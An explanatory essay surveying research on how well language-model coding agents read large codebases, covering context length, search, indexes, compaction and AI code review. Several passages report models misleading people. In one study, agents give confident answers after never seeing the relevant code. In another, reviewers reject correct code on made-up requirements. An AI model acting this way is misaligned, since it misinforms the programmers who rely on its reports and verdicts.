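Unrelated functions make an input longer and may also distract the model. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) separated the two effects in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*. They took short problems that models could usually solve, put the necessary information at the beginning and the question at the end, and filled the space between with essays. The problems included school mathematics, multiple-choice questions, short programs to write, and a simple task in which the model was given the values of 50 variables and had to add three of them.

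One study padded multiple-choice problems to 30,000 tokens and separately tested whether Llama 3.1 8B could recite and answer them. The model recited the information and the question word for word for 970 of 1,000 problems, as well as it did without the padding, but its accuracy at answering the problems was 24.2% lower.

The researchers then replaced the essays with blank space, and performance still fell even though there was no text to confuse the model. In one problem, x1 was 100, x2 was equal to x1 and x3 was x2 + 46. With 25,000 spaces before the question, the model worked out that x2 was 100, then wrote that it did not have the value of x2 and could not find x3.

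In the last version, Du and colleagues masked the padding so that the model could not attend to it. The model used the same text as in the short problem, but with a larger distance between the information and the question. Llama's accuracy on the sum of three variables still fell from 97% to 47% with 30,000 masked tokens, and its success at writing short programs fell from 57.3% to 7.3%. Mistral 7B's scores fell by less, from 66% to 32% and from 34.8% to 26.9%. Diluted attention can't explain these drops, since the padding received no attention. They connect the drops with earlier research suggesting that training leaves models biased towards certain positions.

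Distance between the information and the question doesn't fully explain the drop in accuracy either. When the researchers put the blank space first and kept the information next to the question, accuracy still fell by up to 20 percentage points for Llama and 17 for Mistral.

Du and colleagues report drops of 13.9% to 85% across five models, but some of their results fall outside that range. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0, which they tested on inputs lengthened with blank space, summed variables perfectly at every length. At 30,000 tokens, GPT-4o's success at writing programs fell by only 3.1 points, and Gemini's mathematics score rose by 6.2. The results for Claude are hard to use because the table gives identical figures for two different tasks. So the largest losses the study documents in detail were in two small open models, and even in 2025 the leading models were much less affected.

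The researchers address this by having the model first recite the relevant information, then solve the problem in a new prompt that contains only what it recited. This raised Mistral's accuracy from 35.5% to 66.7% on mathematics problems accompanied by 26,250 tokens of essays. GPT-4o gained at most 4 percentage points on questions about a set of documents.

The same method suits many questions about code. A programmer who wants to know what adding a week's grace period would change could have the model copy out `late_fee` and every passage that mentions when fees begin, then ask the question again with only those passages in the window. This works only if the model can tell which passages are relevant, and the e-mail file might not look relevant until someone has understood it. The method also doesn't shorten the input when the question is whether the code contains any fault, because every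 line is then relevant and the model would have to copy out all of the code.

### Tests on real projects

Models did poorly in early tests on long inputs of real code. Li, Guo and colleagues' *LongCodeU* (2025) found that nine models did much worse once the code exceeded 32,000 tokens, although their windows were supposed to hold 128,000 to one million. On *LongCodeBench* (2025), which tests models on answering questions about real projects and fixing bugs in them, Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 29% to 3% as the inputs grew. The models in both studies are now several generations old.

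Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined in *RepoReasoner* whether models do better when they see more of a project. They took 858 checks, each stating what an expression should equal, from the test files of 14 Python projects and hid the expected values. To work out a hidden value, a model usually has to follow the program through several files.

In one condition, the model received only the files that the test actually uses, up to 10,000 tokens. In two others, it received the files that a standard keyword search ranked highest, up to 10,000 or 30,000 tokens. The table gives the share of correct answers:

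| Model | Right files, 10,000 tokens | Search results, 10,000 tokens | Search results, 30,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 69.1% | 58.5% | 58.3% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 66.6% | 54.1% | 55.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62.4% | 53.9% | 52.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 60.7% | 50.7% | 51.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder 14B | 51.9% | 40.4% | 37.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 50.8% | 36.0% | 40.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 46.8% | 34.1% | 36.7% |

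Tripling the amount of code helped four models and hurt three, though most of the changes were too small to be meaningful. A longer list of search results is more likely to include the relevant files, but it also includes more irrelevant ones, and here the two effects roughly cancelled out. Choosing the right files mattered much more, adding 8.5 to 14.8 percentage points at the same 10,000-token limit.

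Even with the right files, the best model missed almost a third of the answers. Some of these were formatting mistakes, such as writing `abc` instead of the string `'abc'`. Wang and colleagues examined 200 failures by hand and found that wrong values made up between half and 83% of them, depending on the model.

In another task, the model had to list every file that a test runs. The researchers gave it up to 20,000 tokens of code, and in one condition all of that code came from files the test does run. In that condition, 95.2% of the files DeepSeek-R1 named were correct, but it named only 35.7% of the files it should have. Some of the missing files may not have fitted within the token limit. If the result holds more widely, a programmer who asks a model which files a change affects can trust the files it lists but cannot assume that the list is complete.

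These models are from 2025 or earlier, and none was given more than 30,000 tokens to read. The study is good evidence that the choice of files matters, but it can't show how well a current model would use a full window.

### Near-misses and exhaustive searches

Jain and Velingker tested newer models on longer inputs, though with lists of words in place of code. Their basic task is to find five consecutive words in alphabetical order in a list of about 26,000 random eight-letter strings, which takes up 128,000 tokens. In one harder version, they add eight near-misses, runs of five that would be in order if two neighbouring words in the middle changed places. In another, the model has to find the longest run in alphabetical order, without knowing its length in advance. These are the scores with reasoning set to high:

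| Task | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the ordered run of five | 97% | 62% | 43% |
| The same, with near-misses scattered through the list | 1% | 0% | 2% |
| The same, with near-misses grouped around the target | 98% | 70% | 64% |
| Find the longest ordered run | 23% | 12% | 2% |

Every model scored close to zero when eight near-misses were scattered through the list, but eight placed next to the target did no harm. Jain and Velingker suggest that the group stands out from the rest of the list, so a model can go straight to it and compare the candidates, whereas scattered near-misses force it to search the whole list. A model that found all nine candidates and picked one at random would have scored 11%, so in the scattered case the models evidently weren't finding them all.

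The main reason was that they ran out of space to write. Jain and Velingker limited each answer, including its reasoning, to 16,000 tokens, which is less than one token for each word in the list. With a limit of 128,000 tokens, GPT-5.4 scored 92% on the basic task. Its scores on the harder versions also rose but remained lower. A larger limit didn't always help Claude Opus 4.6. When the researchers gave it 64,000 tokens for five of the questions it had failed, it ran out again on some and declined to answer others after writing 50,000 tokens or more.

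The number of items to check also affects performance, even when the number of tokens stays the same. When the researchers used shorter words, fitting 60,000 of them into the same 128,000 tokens, GPT-5.4's score fell from 92% to 10%.

Scores fell much less with words from real documents. Scattered near-misses lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score from 61% to 49%, but GPT-5.4 stayed at 36% and Gemini 3.1 Pro did no worse. The artificial lists therefore partly explain the near-zero scores. An agent could also solve any of these tasks with a short script that checks the whole list in a fraction of a second.

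Codebases contain many near-duplicate functions because programmers copy a function and change a line. A company might have nine versions of `late_fee`, eight of which have the same mistake in the fifth line. If all nine are in one file, a model should easily spot the difference. If they are spread over 100,000 lines under different names, the model first has to notice that they are versions of the same function. A script can find exact copies, but it is much harder to write one that finds every place where a company calculates a fee wrongly.

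### How much of the premise still holds

The leading models no longer have much trouble finding a known passage in a long input. GPT-6 Astra and Muse Spark 1.3 pick out the right one of eight similar texts almost every time, even close to the limit of a one-million-token window. If the question makes clear which function it is about, a developer doesn't need to worry much about whether that function is in the middle of the input.

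It is less certain how well these models work out what code does when the relevant lines are far apart. The studies that found large losses used older models, short inputs, or both, and most did not let the model reason in writing. Written reasoning probably removes much of the difficulty because it brings the relevant lines together, as Du and colleagues' remedy does. A version of SemTrace with a million tokens of related code and a current reasoning model would be a better test than any of the tests above.

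The premise is strongest for questions that depend on every line, such as whether a codebase contains any serious fault. GPT-6.2 Astra accepts at most about 92,000 lines of code, which leaves 128,000 tokens of the window for its reasoning and answer, or about 1.4 tokens per line. It also processes every line without writing anything, and this may be enough for routine code. But tracing `late_fee` for a single customer takes dozens of tokens, and finding the mistake in the fifth line may require trying several customers.

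Giving the model less code at a time leaves more room for reasoning. If a company divides those 92,000 lines into 19 requests of about 5,000 lines each, the model can write roughly 26 tokens per line. But related files may then be split across requests, as they are when a codebase is larger than the window.

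## Reading a codebase too large for the window

The sceptic's fourth premise was that search and notes do not make up for what a model leaves out. When a codebase is many times larger than the window, a model must choose a small part to read before answering a question about it. It may understand that part perfectly and still answer wrongly because the line that settles the question is elsewhere. How often this happens depends on how the model searches, how much it keeps of what it has read, and whether the question makes clear what to look for.

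### Following one question through the code

Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent how late a payment must be before the customer pays a fee. The codebase has several million lines. The agent might proceed like this:

1. It searches every file for `late_fee` and gets 30 matches in 12 files.
2. It opens `fees.py`, which contains the function, and works out that the fee begins when `days_late` reaches 5.
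3. It looks for code that calls the function, to learn what `days_late` counts. A call in `invoice.py` gets the number from another function, `working_days`.
4. It opens a second file with a call, sees that the file belongs to an old report that nothing runs any more, and drops it.
5. It reads `working_days`, which skips weekends and public holidays, and answers that the fee begins five working days after the due date, for customers who owe at least 500 cents.

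By then the agent has read a few hundred lines, or several thousand tokens. If it had stopped after opening `fees.py`, it would have read the function correctly and still misled the programmer about every payment that fell due before a weekend.

*SWE-QA-Pro* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this kind of exploration adds. The agent can search for keywords, view parts of files and run a few read-only commands, with up to 25 steps and a window of 32,000 tokens. Models can answer many questions about famous projects from their training alone, so the researchers chose 26 lesser-known projects and removed the questions that models could answer without opening a file.

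To find those questions, they had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answer all the questions without seeing any code. They then calculated how many standard deviations (a measure of how much a model's scores vary) each score was above or below that model's average. For example, if a model averages 60 with a standard deviation of 10, a score of 75 becomes 1.5. They averaged these values over the three models and dropped the questions with high averages, which left 260 in the final test.

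On these questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 13 points higher when it could explore the code than when it answered directly. Part of this gap comes from how the questions were selected, since they were kept partly because the model had answered them poorly without exploring. Exploration is partly a skill that models can learn. After training on 1,000 recorded explorations and then practicing with automatic feedback, the small open model Qwen3-8B beat GPT-4o by 2.3 points.

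The agents did well on questions about where something is, but worse on questions about design reasons, trade-offs and dependencies that the code doesn't state. Configuration and command-line options were also hard, because a setting may pass through several files and take effect only when the program runs. In the late-fee example, an agent would have more trouble if `working_days` read its list of holidays from a file whose name was itself a setting.

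### Searching by similarity

A text search for `late_fee` misses a function called `overdue_charge` that does the same job. Similarity search can find both. A program cuts the codebase into passages, and a small model turns each passage into a list of numbers, giving similar lists to passages with similar meanings. The program stores the lists in an index. When a question arrives, the program converts it the same way and returns the passages whose lists are closest to the question's.

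*Deep Agentic Search for Repository-Level Code Question Answering* (Rafiei Oskooei, Ilci and colleagues, 2026) compares an agent that uses such an index with a design that several popular coding agents have adopted. In that design, one model plans the work and delegates the searching to a sub-agent, a second copy of the model with its own context window. The sub-agent searches for exact words, reads files and sends back a short report, which keeps irrelevant code out of the planner's window.

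The researchers asked both agents 720 questions about 15 public Python projects, using four models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the answers, and its grades matched those of the majority of three software engineers on 84% of a sample of 800.

| Model | Index: correct answers | Index: cost per correct answer | Delegated search: correct answers | Delegated search: cost per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
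| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 48.4% | $0.21 | 42.8% | $0.44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.2% | $1.05 | 44.2% | $1.53 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.3% | $0.18 | 39.7% | $0.86 |
| Qwen3-235B | 68.8% | $0.01 | 58.2% | $0.29 |
| All four | 65.2% | $0.32 | 46.2% | $0.74 |

The index agent scored higher with every model. Without Gemini 3 Flash, its overall lead shrinks from 19 percentage points to about 9. The lead also narrowed as the projects grew, but the index agent still scored clearly higher on the largest project, which has about 861,000 lines.

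This is poor evidence against searching for exact words, because the study didn't test an agent that did so without delegating. Of the delegating agent's 990 failures, 414 (41.8%) happened at the hand-off, where the sub-agent's report was unusable or the planner failed to use it. The agent with the index failed to find the right code more often, in 338 cases compared with 242 for the delegating agent, out of about 2,880 answers each. Some hand-off failures may hide searches that would have failed anyway, but delegation looks like a bigger problem than the search method.

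In 91% of the hand-off failures, the agent still gave a fluent, confident answer, so a programmer would have no reason to suspect that the planner had never seen the relevant code. The planner made fewer than a third of the delegating agent's tool calls and relied on the sub-agent's account of the rest.

Delegation may be more useful in long sessions, where a cluttered window would harm later tasks. The researchers asked each question in a new session, so they couldn't observe this benefit. They also tested the index on code that didn't change. In a project with many edits a day, an index can fall behind the code, and Rafiei Oskooei and colleagues point out that the resulting errors are hard to notice. Indexing all 15 projects cost less than a dollar, so keeping an index current costs little, but someone has to build and maintain the system that updates it.

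Both of Rafiei Oskooei and colleagues' agents did best on "why" questions, whereas Lyu and colleagues found that explanations of design were among the hardest. This difference between the two question sets may reflect memory. People have discussed the design of well-known projects in public for years, so models may have learned the reasons for it in training. They would not have this help with a company's private code.

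Even a search that returns relevant passages can omit what the reader needs. *Rivet* (Pan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has to write a function for checking whether a value can be stored in JSON, a common data format. A similarity search returns other code about JSON but may leave out the project's own helper functions, the code that will call the new function, and the settings it must follow, because these don't resemble the request.

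The Rivet system starts from the files that match the request and follows links from them, such as imports, calls and configuration. It then fits what it finds into a fixed token limit, shortening less important functions to their first lines before dropping them. With limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, it raised the share of correct programs by an average of 3.7 to 5.2 percentage points over the best alternative. GPT-5-mini with Rivet did better than GPT-5 without it and cost 73% to 85% less.

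These limits are tiny by current standards, and the task was to write code. Still, the result supports following links in addition to ranking passages by resemblance. Following links only works if the links exist in the code. If the program that e-mails customers on the fourth day counts the days itself and never calls `late_fee`, no chain of imports and calls connects the two.

### Giving the model a map

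Another approach is to prepare a description of the whole codebase in advance. The model reads it before every task and doesn't have to guess what to search for. Liu, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *AOCI*, designed an index of this kind with one short entry per file. An entry for the late-fee file might look like this:

```
fees.py[SB7T]: F:late-payment fees | R:invoice.py | A:late_fee |
S:three days' grace, 25 cents a day, no fee under 500,
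cap at a tenth of the balance
```

The tag in square brackets places this imaginary file in the service layer (S) and the billing module (B), rates its importance 7 out of 9, and marks it as very short (T). The four fields after it give the file's function, the related files, what other code can call, and the main design details. A language model writes the entries, and when a file changes, only that file's entry has to be rewritten.

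The researchers asked three models 30 questions about each of four projects, and varied what the models received:

| What the model received | Average score |
|---|---|
| The files that contain the answer | 90.1% |
| The AOCI index | 65.0% |
| Source code, up to 200,000 tokens | 38.0% |
| Summaries in ordinary prose | 35.6% |
| An outline of functions and classes | 34.9% |
| The files that best match the question's keywords | 34.4% |

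The index did much better than every other method that doesn't require knowing the answer in advance, and used a fifth as many tokens as the source code. It scored 97.7% on finding the right file, close to the 98.3% for models that were given the right files. It scored only 45.7% on questions that required listing every file or field involved in something. On one project, models scored 10.5 percentage points higher on these questions with the source code than with the index, because the answers required exact names that the index had merged into general descriptions.

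The comparison with source code is less impressive than it looks because the researchers chose files by size until they had 200,000 tokens, which left out most of each project. The projects have about 58,000 to 148,000 lines, so at ten tokens a line the two smallest would fit entirely in a one-million-token window. A fairer test today would give a model all the code.

Liu and colleagues also tried the index on 19 development tasks in five commercial systems, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 throughout. They found no defects in the work done with the index, and 39 defects across 12 tasks in the work of three coding agents that explored the code themselves. The index runs cost about $9 in total, while each agent's runs cost $133 to $164.

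Agents can miss relevant code when they explore a codebase. In one task, adding a field to some stored data required changes to four database queries, but all three agents found only two of them. In a different system, written in Go, two agents missed the same field in four queries. Go's compiler catches many mistakes, but it accepted this one because the missing field defaulted to zero.

The count of zero defects deserves caution. Members of the research team did each task once per method, working on systems they had built themselves. When they used the index, they worked by conversing with the model, so their own knowledge may have helped. Claude Opus 4.6 then looked for defects using the full index as its guide, so it could have missed defects involving anything the index omits.

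An index can still reveal a connection that nobody searched for. A model that reads the whole index before changing the grace period has a good chance of noticing the conflict if the entry for the e-mail file includes "tells customers on day 4 that fees have begun", but almost none if the entry has only "sends payment reminders". The choice of details therefore matters a great deal. In a test on one project, removing the field for design details cut the score from 73.5% to 53.5%.

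The index also grows with the codebase. The largest project in the study averages about 250 lines per file. At that rate, a codebase of 50 million lines would have 200,000 files. With 50 tokens per entry, the index would take ten million tokens, or ten full windows. The model would then have to search the index, and could miss entries just as it can miss files.

### Shortening the code itself

Compression is meant to keep all of the code in less space. *On the Effectiveness of Context Compression for Repository-Level Tasks* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests three kinds on small Qwen2.5 models. The first deletes the words and symbols that seem least informative. The second trains a component to turn the code into a short series of lists of numbers that the model can use in place of text. The third turns the code into a picture for a model that accepts images.

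The number lists worked best. At a quarter of the original length, they gave results up to 28.3% better than the full code, measured by how closely the model's output matched a reference program. The researchers think compression filtered out irrelevant material, but they had trained the compressing component on more than 10,000 examples from the same collection as the test, which may account for some of the gain. Deleting text worked only in moderation. When the researchers cut the code to between a seventh and a twelfth of its length, the models wrote new functions no better than with no project code. Using pictures or deleting text could each halve the time the models took to answer.

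The test measured how well a model writes code that resembles a reference, so it can't show whether a model still understands compressed code. Compression is likely to hurt fault-finding most. The correct version of `late_fee` uses `range(1, days_late + 1)` and the faulty one uses `range(1, days_late)`, so a compressed version that loses the `+ 1` makes the two look the same.

### Instructions for the agent

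Many projects now contain a file of instructions, usually named something like AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, that coding agents read at the start of a session. These files mostly describe the project's conventions and architecture, so an agent could learn from them what an experienced colleague would tell a new developer on the first day.

The measured benefit of such files is small so far. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Farrag, 2026) cites a 2026 study by Gloaguen and colleagues, which found that the files have little effect on agents' success on benchmark tasks and raise the cost. It also cites work by Arabat and Sayagh, in which the share of accepted pull requests rose in some projects and fell in others after they added a file.

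Russo (2026), in *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters*, found instruction files in 169 of 316 public projects. Projects differed greatly in how long agents' pull requests waited and how often maintainers rejected them, but whether a project had an instruction file or a stated policy on AI explained almost none of those differences. This is weak evidence about any particular file, because Russo recorded only whether a file existed, not what it contained.

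One plausible reason for the small effect is that agents can discover most conventions by reading a few files. An instruction should be more useful when it records something the agent wouldn't look for. For example, "The e-mail templates repeat the grace period" would direct an agent to a file it might otherwise miss. However, somebody has to foresee that this connection matters, and a project with thousands of them can't list them all in a file that the agent reads every time.

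### What compaction loses, and how notes help

An agent that has found the right code can lose it when the window fills and compaction replaces the record of its earlier work with a summary. OpenAI acknowledges that each compaction can leave out details such as why a fix failed or how a component behaves. Without such details, the agent may try the same fix again or build on a component it had already found to be faulty.

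The losses compound because each summary partly summarises the one before. If a detail had a 90% chance of surviving each compaction, its chance of surviving five would be 0.9^5, or 59%. Each summary also keeps what seemed important when the model wrote it, so the losses aren't random.

With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI gave Codex, its coding agent, a different way to keep information across context windows. The model keeps notes that carry over from one window to the next, so it doesn't have to compress them again each time. It can also search the earlier windows for details missing from the notes, such as a test result from the first hour. OpenAI launched the feature as an experiment, planned to make it the default for Astra within weeks, and gave no figures on how much it helps.

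This is better than a summary because the information still exists, but the model needs a reason to look for it. Suppose the agent opened the e-mail file early in a session while working on something else, and hours later decides to extend the grace period to a week. Searching its earlier windows for "grace" or "fee" might find the file, but the agent would run that search only if it suspected it had seen something relevant.

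A sub-agent's report to its planner has the same weakness as compaction, because both shorten a long record before anyone knows which parts will matter. If the planner could search the sub-agent's full record, as Astra can search its earlier windows, it might recover from some of the hand-off failures that Rafiei Oskooei and colleagues counted.

### Whether a larger codebase is harder to read

The sceptics' complaint was that models get worse as a system grows. Larger systems usually bring larger tasks, but system size and task size can have different effects. Changing one label is a small task even in a codebase of ten million lines, while rewriting most of a 5,000-line program is a large one.

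The best test of codebase size is Shi, Tsien and colleagues' *VEX-BENCH* (2026), which covers a common security problem. When someone discovers a flaw in a shared software library, every company that uses the library has to find out whether its own software is affected. Often it isn't, perhaps because the program never calls the faulty function. The researchers collected 75 real cases from 35 projects of about 10,000 to four million lines, and security specialists determined the right answers. An agent received the project and the flaw's public reference number, and could search the web for details.

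The flaw affected the project in only 22 of the 75 cases, so an agent that always answered "not affected" would be right 71% of the time. The researchers therefore used F1, which ignores correct answers of that kind. It combines precision, here the share of alarms that are right, with recall, the share of affected cases that the agent catches:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose 22 cases warrant an alarm, and an agent raises one in 18 cases and is right in 16 of them. Its precision is 16/18, or 89%, and its recall is 16/22, or 73%. This gives an F1 of 80%, close to GPT-5.5's average result. F1 is closer to the lower of the two values than a simple average would be, so an agent can't do well by flagging everything or by flagging only the most obvious case.

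Shi and colleagues sorted the cases by lines of code and calculated F1 for successive groups of 25. In the group with the largest projects, GPT-5.5 scored 85.0% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 84.5%, both higher than their averages over all 75 cases. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score fell from 83.2% in the group with the smallest projects to 71.0% in the group with the largest.

The figures for DeepSeek-V4-Pro don't establish that size caused the drop. Its F1 over the whole test had a standard deviation of 11.9 points across three runs, about as much as the drop itself. The groups are also small, so a single case can account for most of the difference. For example, if the flaw affects the project in seven of 25 cases, an agent that catches six with one false alarm has an F1 of 86%, while an agent that catches five with one false alarm has an F1 of 77%. The other two models' good results are subject to the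 same uncertainty, although they would be unlikely if size did a lot of harm.

When the agents judged a project safe, they also had to categorize the reason, for instance that the project never reaches the faulty code or that its settings prevent an attack. They did worse at this than at judging safety, and their scores varied more in large projects. GPT-5.5 judged 89.3% of cases correctly but gave the right category for only 78.2%. The researchers reviewed five cases in which it had credited the settings when the official answer was unreachable code, and found both explanations valid in four.

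Size probably mattered so little because the agent starts with a known flaw in a known library. It can search for the library's name and follow the few places that use it, and a project with four million lines may have no more of those than one with 40,000. GPT-5.5 processed about 700,000 tokens per case, which cost $1.08, while the median project has around 2.7 million tokens of code. Agents also did far better than two standard scanners, which mainly compare library names and versions and reached F1 scores of only 40.5% and 36.1%.

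### Whether a larger task is harder

The size of the task has a clearer effect. Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions*, turned records of programmers working with coding agents into 242 tasks from 61 public projects. Each task has a written description and hidden tests, and a language model also checks whether the code is good enough to accept. They ran four models (GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Terra, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3) in each of three agent programs, with three attempts per combination, for a total of 36 attempts at each task.

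The best combination, Kimi K3 running in Codex, succeeded on 39.3% of its attempts. For the 239 tasks with a full set of results, the researchers compared those that no attempt solved with the rest. The figures for lines and files refer to the programmers' original solutions:

| Median | Never solved (61 tasks) | Solved at least once (178 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Lines changed | 766 | 367.5 |
| Files changed | 11 | 7 |
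| Length of the description, in characters | 3,116 | 2,516.5 |

Projects with large changes may also have been difficult in other ways, which could have produced this pattern. So the researchers also compared tasks within the same project, where the size of the codebase varies much less. The correlation between the number of changed lines and the success rate was −0.42, a moderate tendency for larger changes to fail more often.

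Agents may fail large tasks for reasons other than poor reading. More requirements mean more chances to get one wrong. If an agent has an independent 95% chance of meeting each requirement, it completes a task with eight requirements 66% of the time and one with 16 only 44% of the time. The hidden tests also reject some correct solutions. In a sample of 30 tasks whose tests the researchers had revised, the final tests still rejected 34% of GPT-5.6 Terra's correct solutions and 49% of GPT-5.5's. If larger changes are more likely to be wrongly rejected, part of the correlation comes from the tests.

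Still, a change that touches 11 files requires the agent to find all 11 and keep track of how they relate, while a change to one file requires much less reading. Liu and colleagues saw a similar pattern in their commercial systems. On simple changes to one of the systems, agents that explored the code used about nine times as many tokens as agents that worked from the index. On changes that crossed several modules, they used 31 times as many.

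### What happens in real projects

Benchmark tasks are self-contained, but in everyday work an agent's pull request may overlook something elsewhere in the codebase. To study the effect of codebase size, Farrag examined 92,042 review comments on agents' pull requests in 2,034 public projects and counted those that name existing code outside the proposed change. A typical comment reads, in full, "Use rootedParentOf util function." The function was already in a file that the pull request didn't touch.

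About 6.5% of the comments named outside code. The true share is probably higher, since Farrag's automatic method missed more than half of the references that a closer check of a sample found. The odds of such a comment rose by a factor of 1.35 for each tenfold increase in the number of code files, which would raise a share of 6.5% to about 8.6%.

The increase occurred mainly between small and mid-sized projects. Above 1,500 code files, the estimated factor was 0.97, but this estimate is too uncertain to rule out a substantial rise or fall. Comments on people's pull requests in the same projects showed almost the same overall increase, by a factor of 1.41 compared with 1.40 for agents. In some of Farrag's other comparisons, the rise was slightly steeper for agents, but the difference depended on the method.

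One explanation is that contributors see a smaller share of a larger codebase and so overlook more of it. Another is that a larger codebase contains more functions for reviewers to mention. Farrag's data fit both explanations, and under either one they give no good reason to think that codebase size is a special problem for agents. However, many of the agents were working for developers who knew the project, so the data don't compare agents alone with people alone.

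Russo compared 392 projects by how long agents' pull requests waited until someone accepted or closed them. About two-fifths of the variation in waiting time was between projects rather than among pull requests in the same project, even after Russo accounted for the pull request's size, the agent, and the project's popularity, programming language, activity, age and size. Codebase size (measured by disk space) and age together explained less than 1% of the remaining differences between projects.

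Projects also differed more in how they handled agents' pull requests than people's, with 1.76 times the variance between projects. Something about individual projects other than their size evidently matters a great deal. Russo's data can't show whether it is related to how well agents understand the code, because waiting time also depends on how busy the maintainers are and whether they review the code at all. More than half of agents' accepted pull requests were merged within six minutes.

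### Knowing what to look for

Stripe's migration involved a huge codebase, but the task suited search. In a migration, programmers can usually describe the old pattern exactly, so an agent can search for every instance, and tests can catch many of the mistakes. Anthropic, which sells the model and published the account, doesn't say how many places the agent missed. That number matters because three agents working in a much smaller system each found only two of the four queries they needed to change.

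Together with VEX-Bench, the migration suggests that agents can cope with very large codebases when they know what they are looking for. The concern about limited context windows is much stronger when they don't. Neither `late_fee` nor a request to extend the grace period gives the agent a reason to look at the e-mail program. In the test described earlier, DeepSeek-R1 named only about a third of the files it should have, though nearly all the files it named were right. A programmer can't tell from such a list whether any files are missing.

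A company could deal with this particular change by having a model read all 50 million lines in about 500 windows, asking in each one whether anything depends on when late fees begin. Because the question contains the necessary information, the e-mail file doesn't have to be in the same window as `late_fee`. Such a pass would cost about $4,000, which is affordable for an important change but not for every one of the hundreds of pull requests that a large company handles in a day. Someone would also have to check the answers, and if the model wrongly flagged 1% of 200,000 files, that would mean looking through 2,000 of them.

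Reading the whole codebase helps only if someone has thought of the right question. Suppose a programmer speeds up the invoicing program by changing the order in which it writes invoices, but a nightly program in another department treats the first invoice in the file as the oldest. No shared name links the two programs, and the programmer may not realise that anyone could depend on the order. An agent could probably find the nightly program if someone asked what relies on the order of the invoices. It might also come up with that question itself if told to list everything that had changed about the output and then search for code that depends on each item. None of the studies above measured how often models think of the right question.

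## How far an AI reviewer's verdict can be trusted

The sceptic's fifth premise was that nobody can rely on a model's verdict on a codebase. That verdict may be that the code has a fault or that it has none. People can check a reported fault for themselves, but they usually have to take an approval on trust. A model could therefore be very good at finding faults even if its approval is weak evidence that the code has no faults.

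### Finding a fault and ruling one out

If a model reports that `late_fee` undercharges a customer who is four days late, the report's correctness doesn't depend on how the model found the case or how many mistakes it made elsewhere.

"There is no fault" is a claim about every input and every path through the code's branches. The number of paths can double with each branch, so a function with 20 independent yes-or-no decisions in a row has 2^20 paths, or about a million. Good readers reason about many paths at once, for instance that the cap limits the fee however late the payment is. Such reasoning can cover every case, but one wrong step invalidates it, and a bare approval doesn't show the steps.

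An AI reviewer can be right about the fault it reports and still miss others, as happened with curl, a widely used program for transferring data. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (May 2026), curl's maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, reported that Anthropic's Mythos model had found one vulnerability, a fault that an attacker could exploit. A community effort then found 18 more, one of which had been in the code for 25 years, according to SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl*. These 18 were of low or medium severity, so they don't show that Mythos misses serious faults.

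A count of faults found has the same limitation, because fifty correct reports could cover all the faults in a codebase or a tenth of them. To measure misses, researchers need code whose faults they already know, so they usually plant faults or collect ones that people have fixed.

### What a flag and an approval are worth

Suppose a company receives 1,000 changes, of which 50 are faulty. Its AI reviewer catches 80% of the faulty changes and wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones. It therefore flags 40 faulty changes and 95 sound ones, so about 30% of its 135 flags are correct. The reviewer approves the other 865 changes, 10 of which are faulty.

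An approval still lowers the chance that a change is faulty, from 5% before the review to 10/865, or 1.2%. That risk may be acceptable for a page layout but far too high for a payment system.

The same reviewer looks very different when the share of faulty changes differs:

| Faulty changes per 1,000 | Faulty changes caught | False alarms | Flags that are right | Faulty changes approved | Approvals that are wrong |
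|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 99 | 7% | 2 | 0.2% |
| 50 | 40 | 95 | 30% | 10 | 1.2% |
| 200 | 160 | 80 | 67% | 40 | 5.3% |
| 500 | 400 | 50 | 89% | 100 | 18.2% |

In general, if p is the share of changes that are faulty, c the share of faulty changes the reviewer catches, and f the share of sound changes it flags, then the share of flags that are right is

pc / (pc + (1 − p)f)

Many tests of AI reviewers use equal numbers of faulty and sound programs, as in the last row. If 89% of a reviewer's flags are correct in such a test, only 7% could be correct in a careful team's project, simply because fewer of the programs there are faulty.

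When faults are rare, how far a flag can be trusted depends mostly on the false alarm rate. With 50 faulty changes, halving that rate to 5% raises the share of correct flags from 30% to 46%, while raising the catch rate from 80% to 90% raises it only to 32%. The higher catch rate makes approvals more reliable than the lower false alarm rate does, because it halves the number of faulty changes that are approved.

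### How often models reject correct code

Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, found false alarm rates far above 10%. They took more than 700 short Python tasks from three public collections. Each task had a correct and a faulty program, and they asked five models whether each program met its written requirement. The models, which couldn't run the code, were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and two small open ones.

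On one collection of programs, GPT-4o rejected 26.2% of the correct ones when it had to give only a verdict, and 73.2% when it also had to explain each rejection and propose a fix. It approved 2.4% of the faulty programs with the shorter prompt and none with the longer one. The longer prompt therefore made GPT-4o stricter but no better at telling correct programs from faulty ones.

In 48% of the wrong rejections, the model's stated reason was a logic error, often without an example of an input on which the program would fail. In another 14%, the reason was a made-up requirement. Even when a model rightly rejected a faulty program, its explanation often misidentified the kind of mistake, although it usually described the symptoms correctly.

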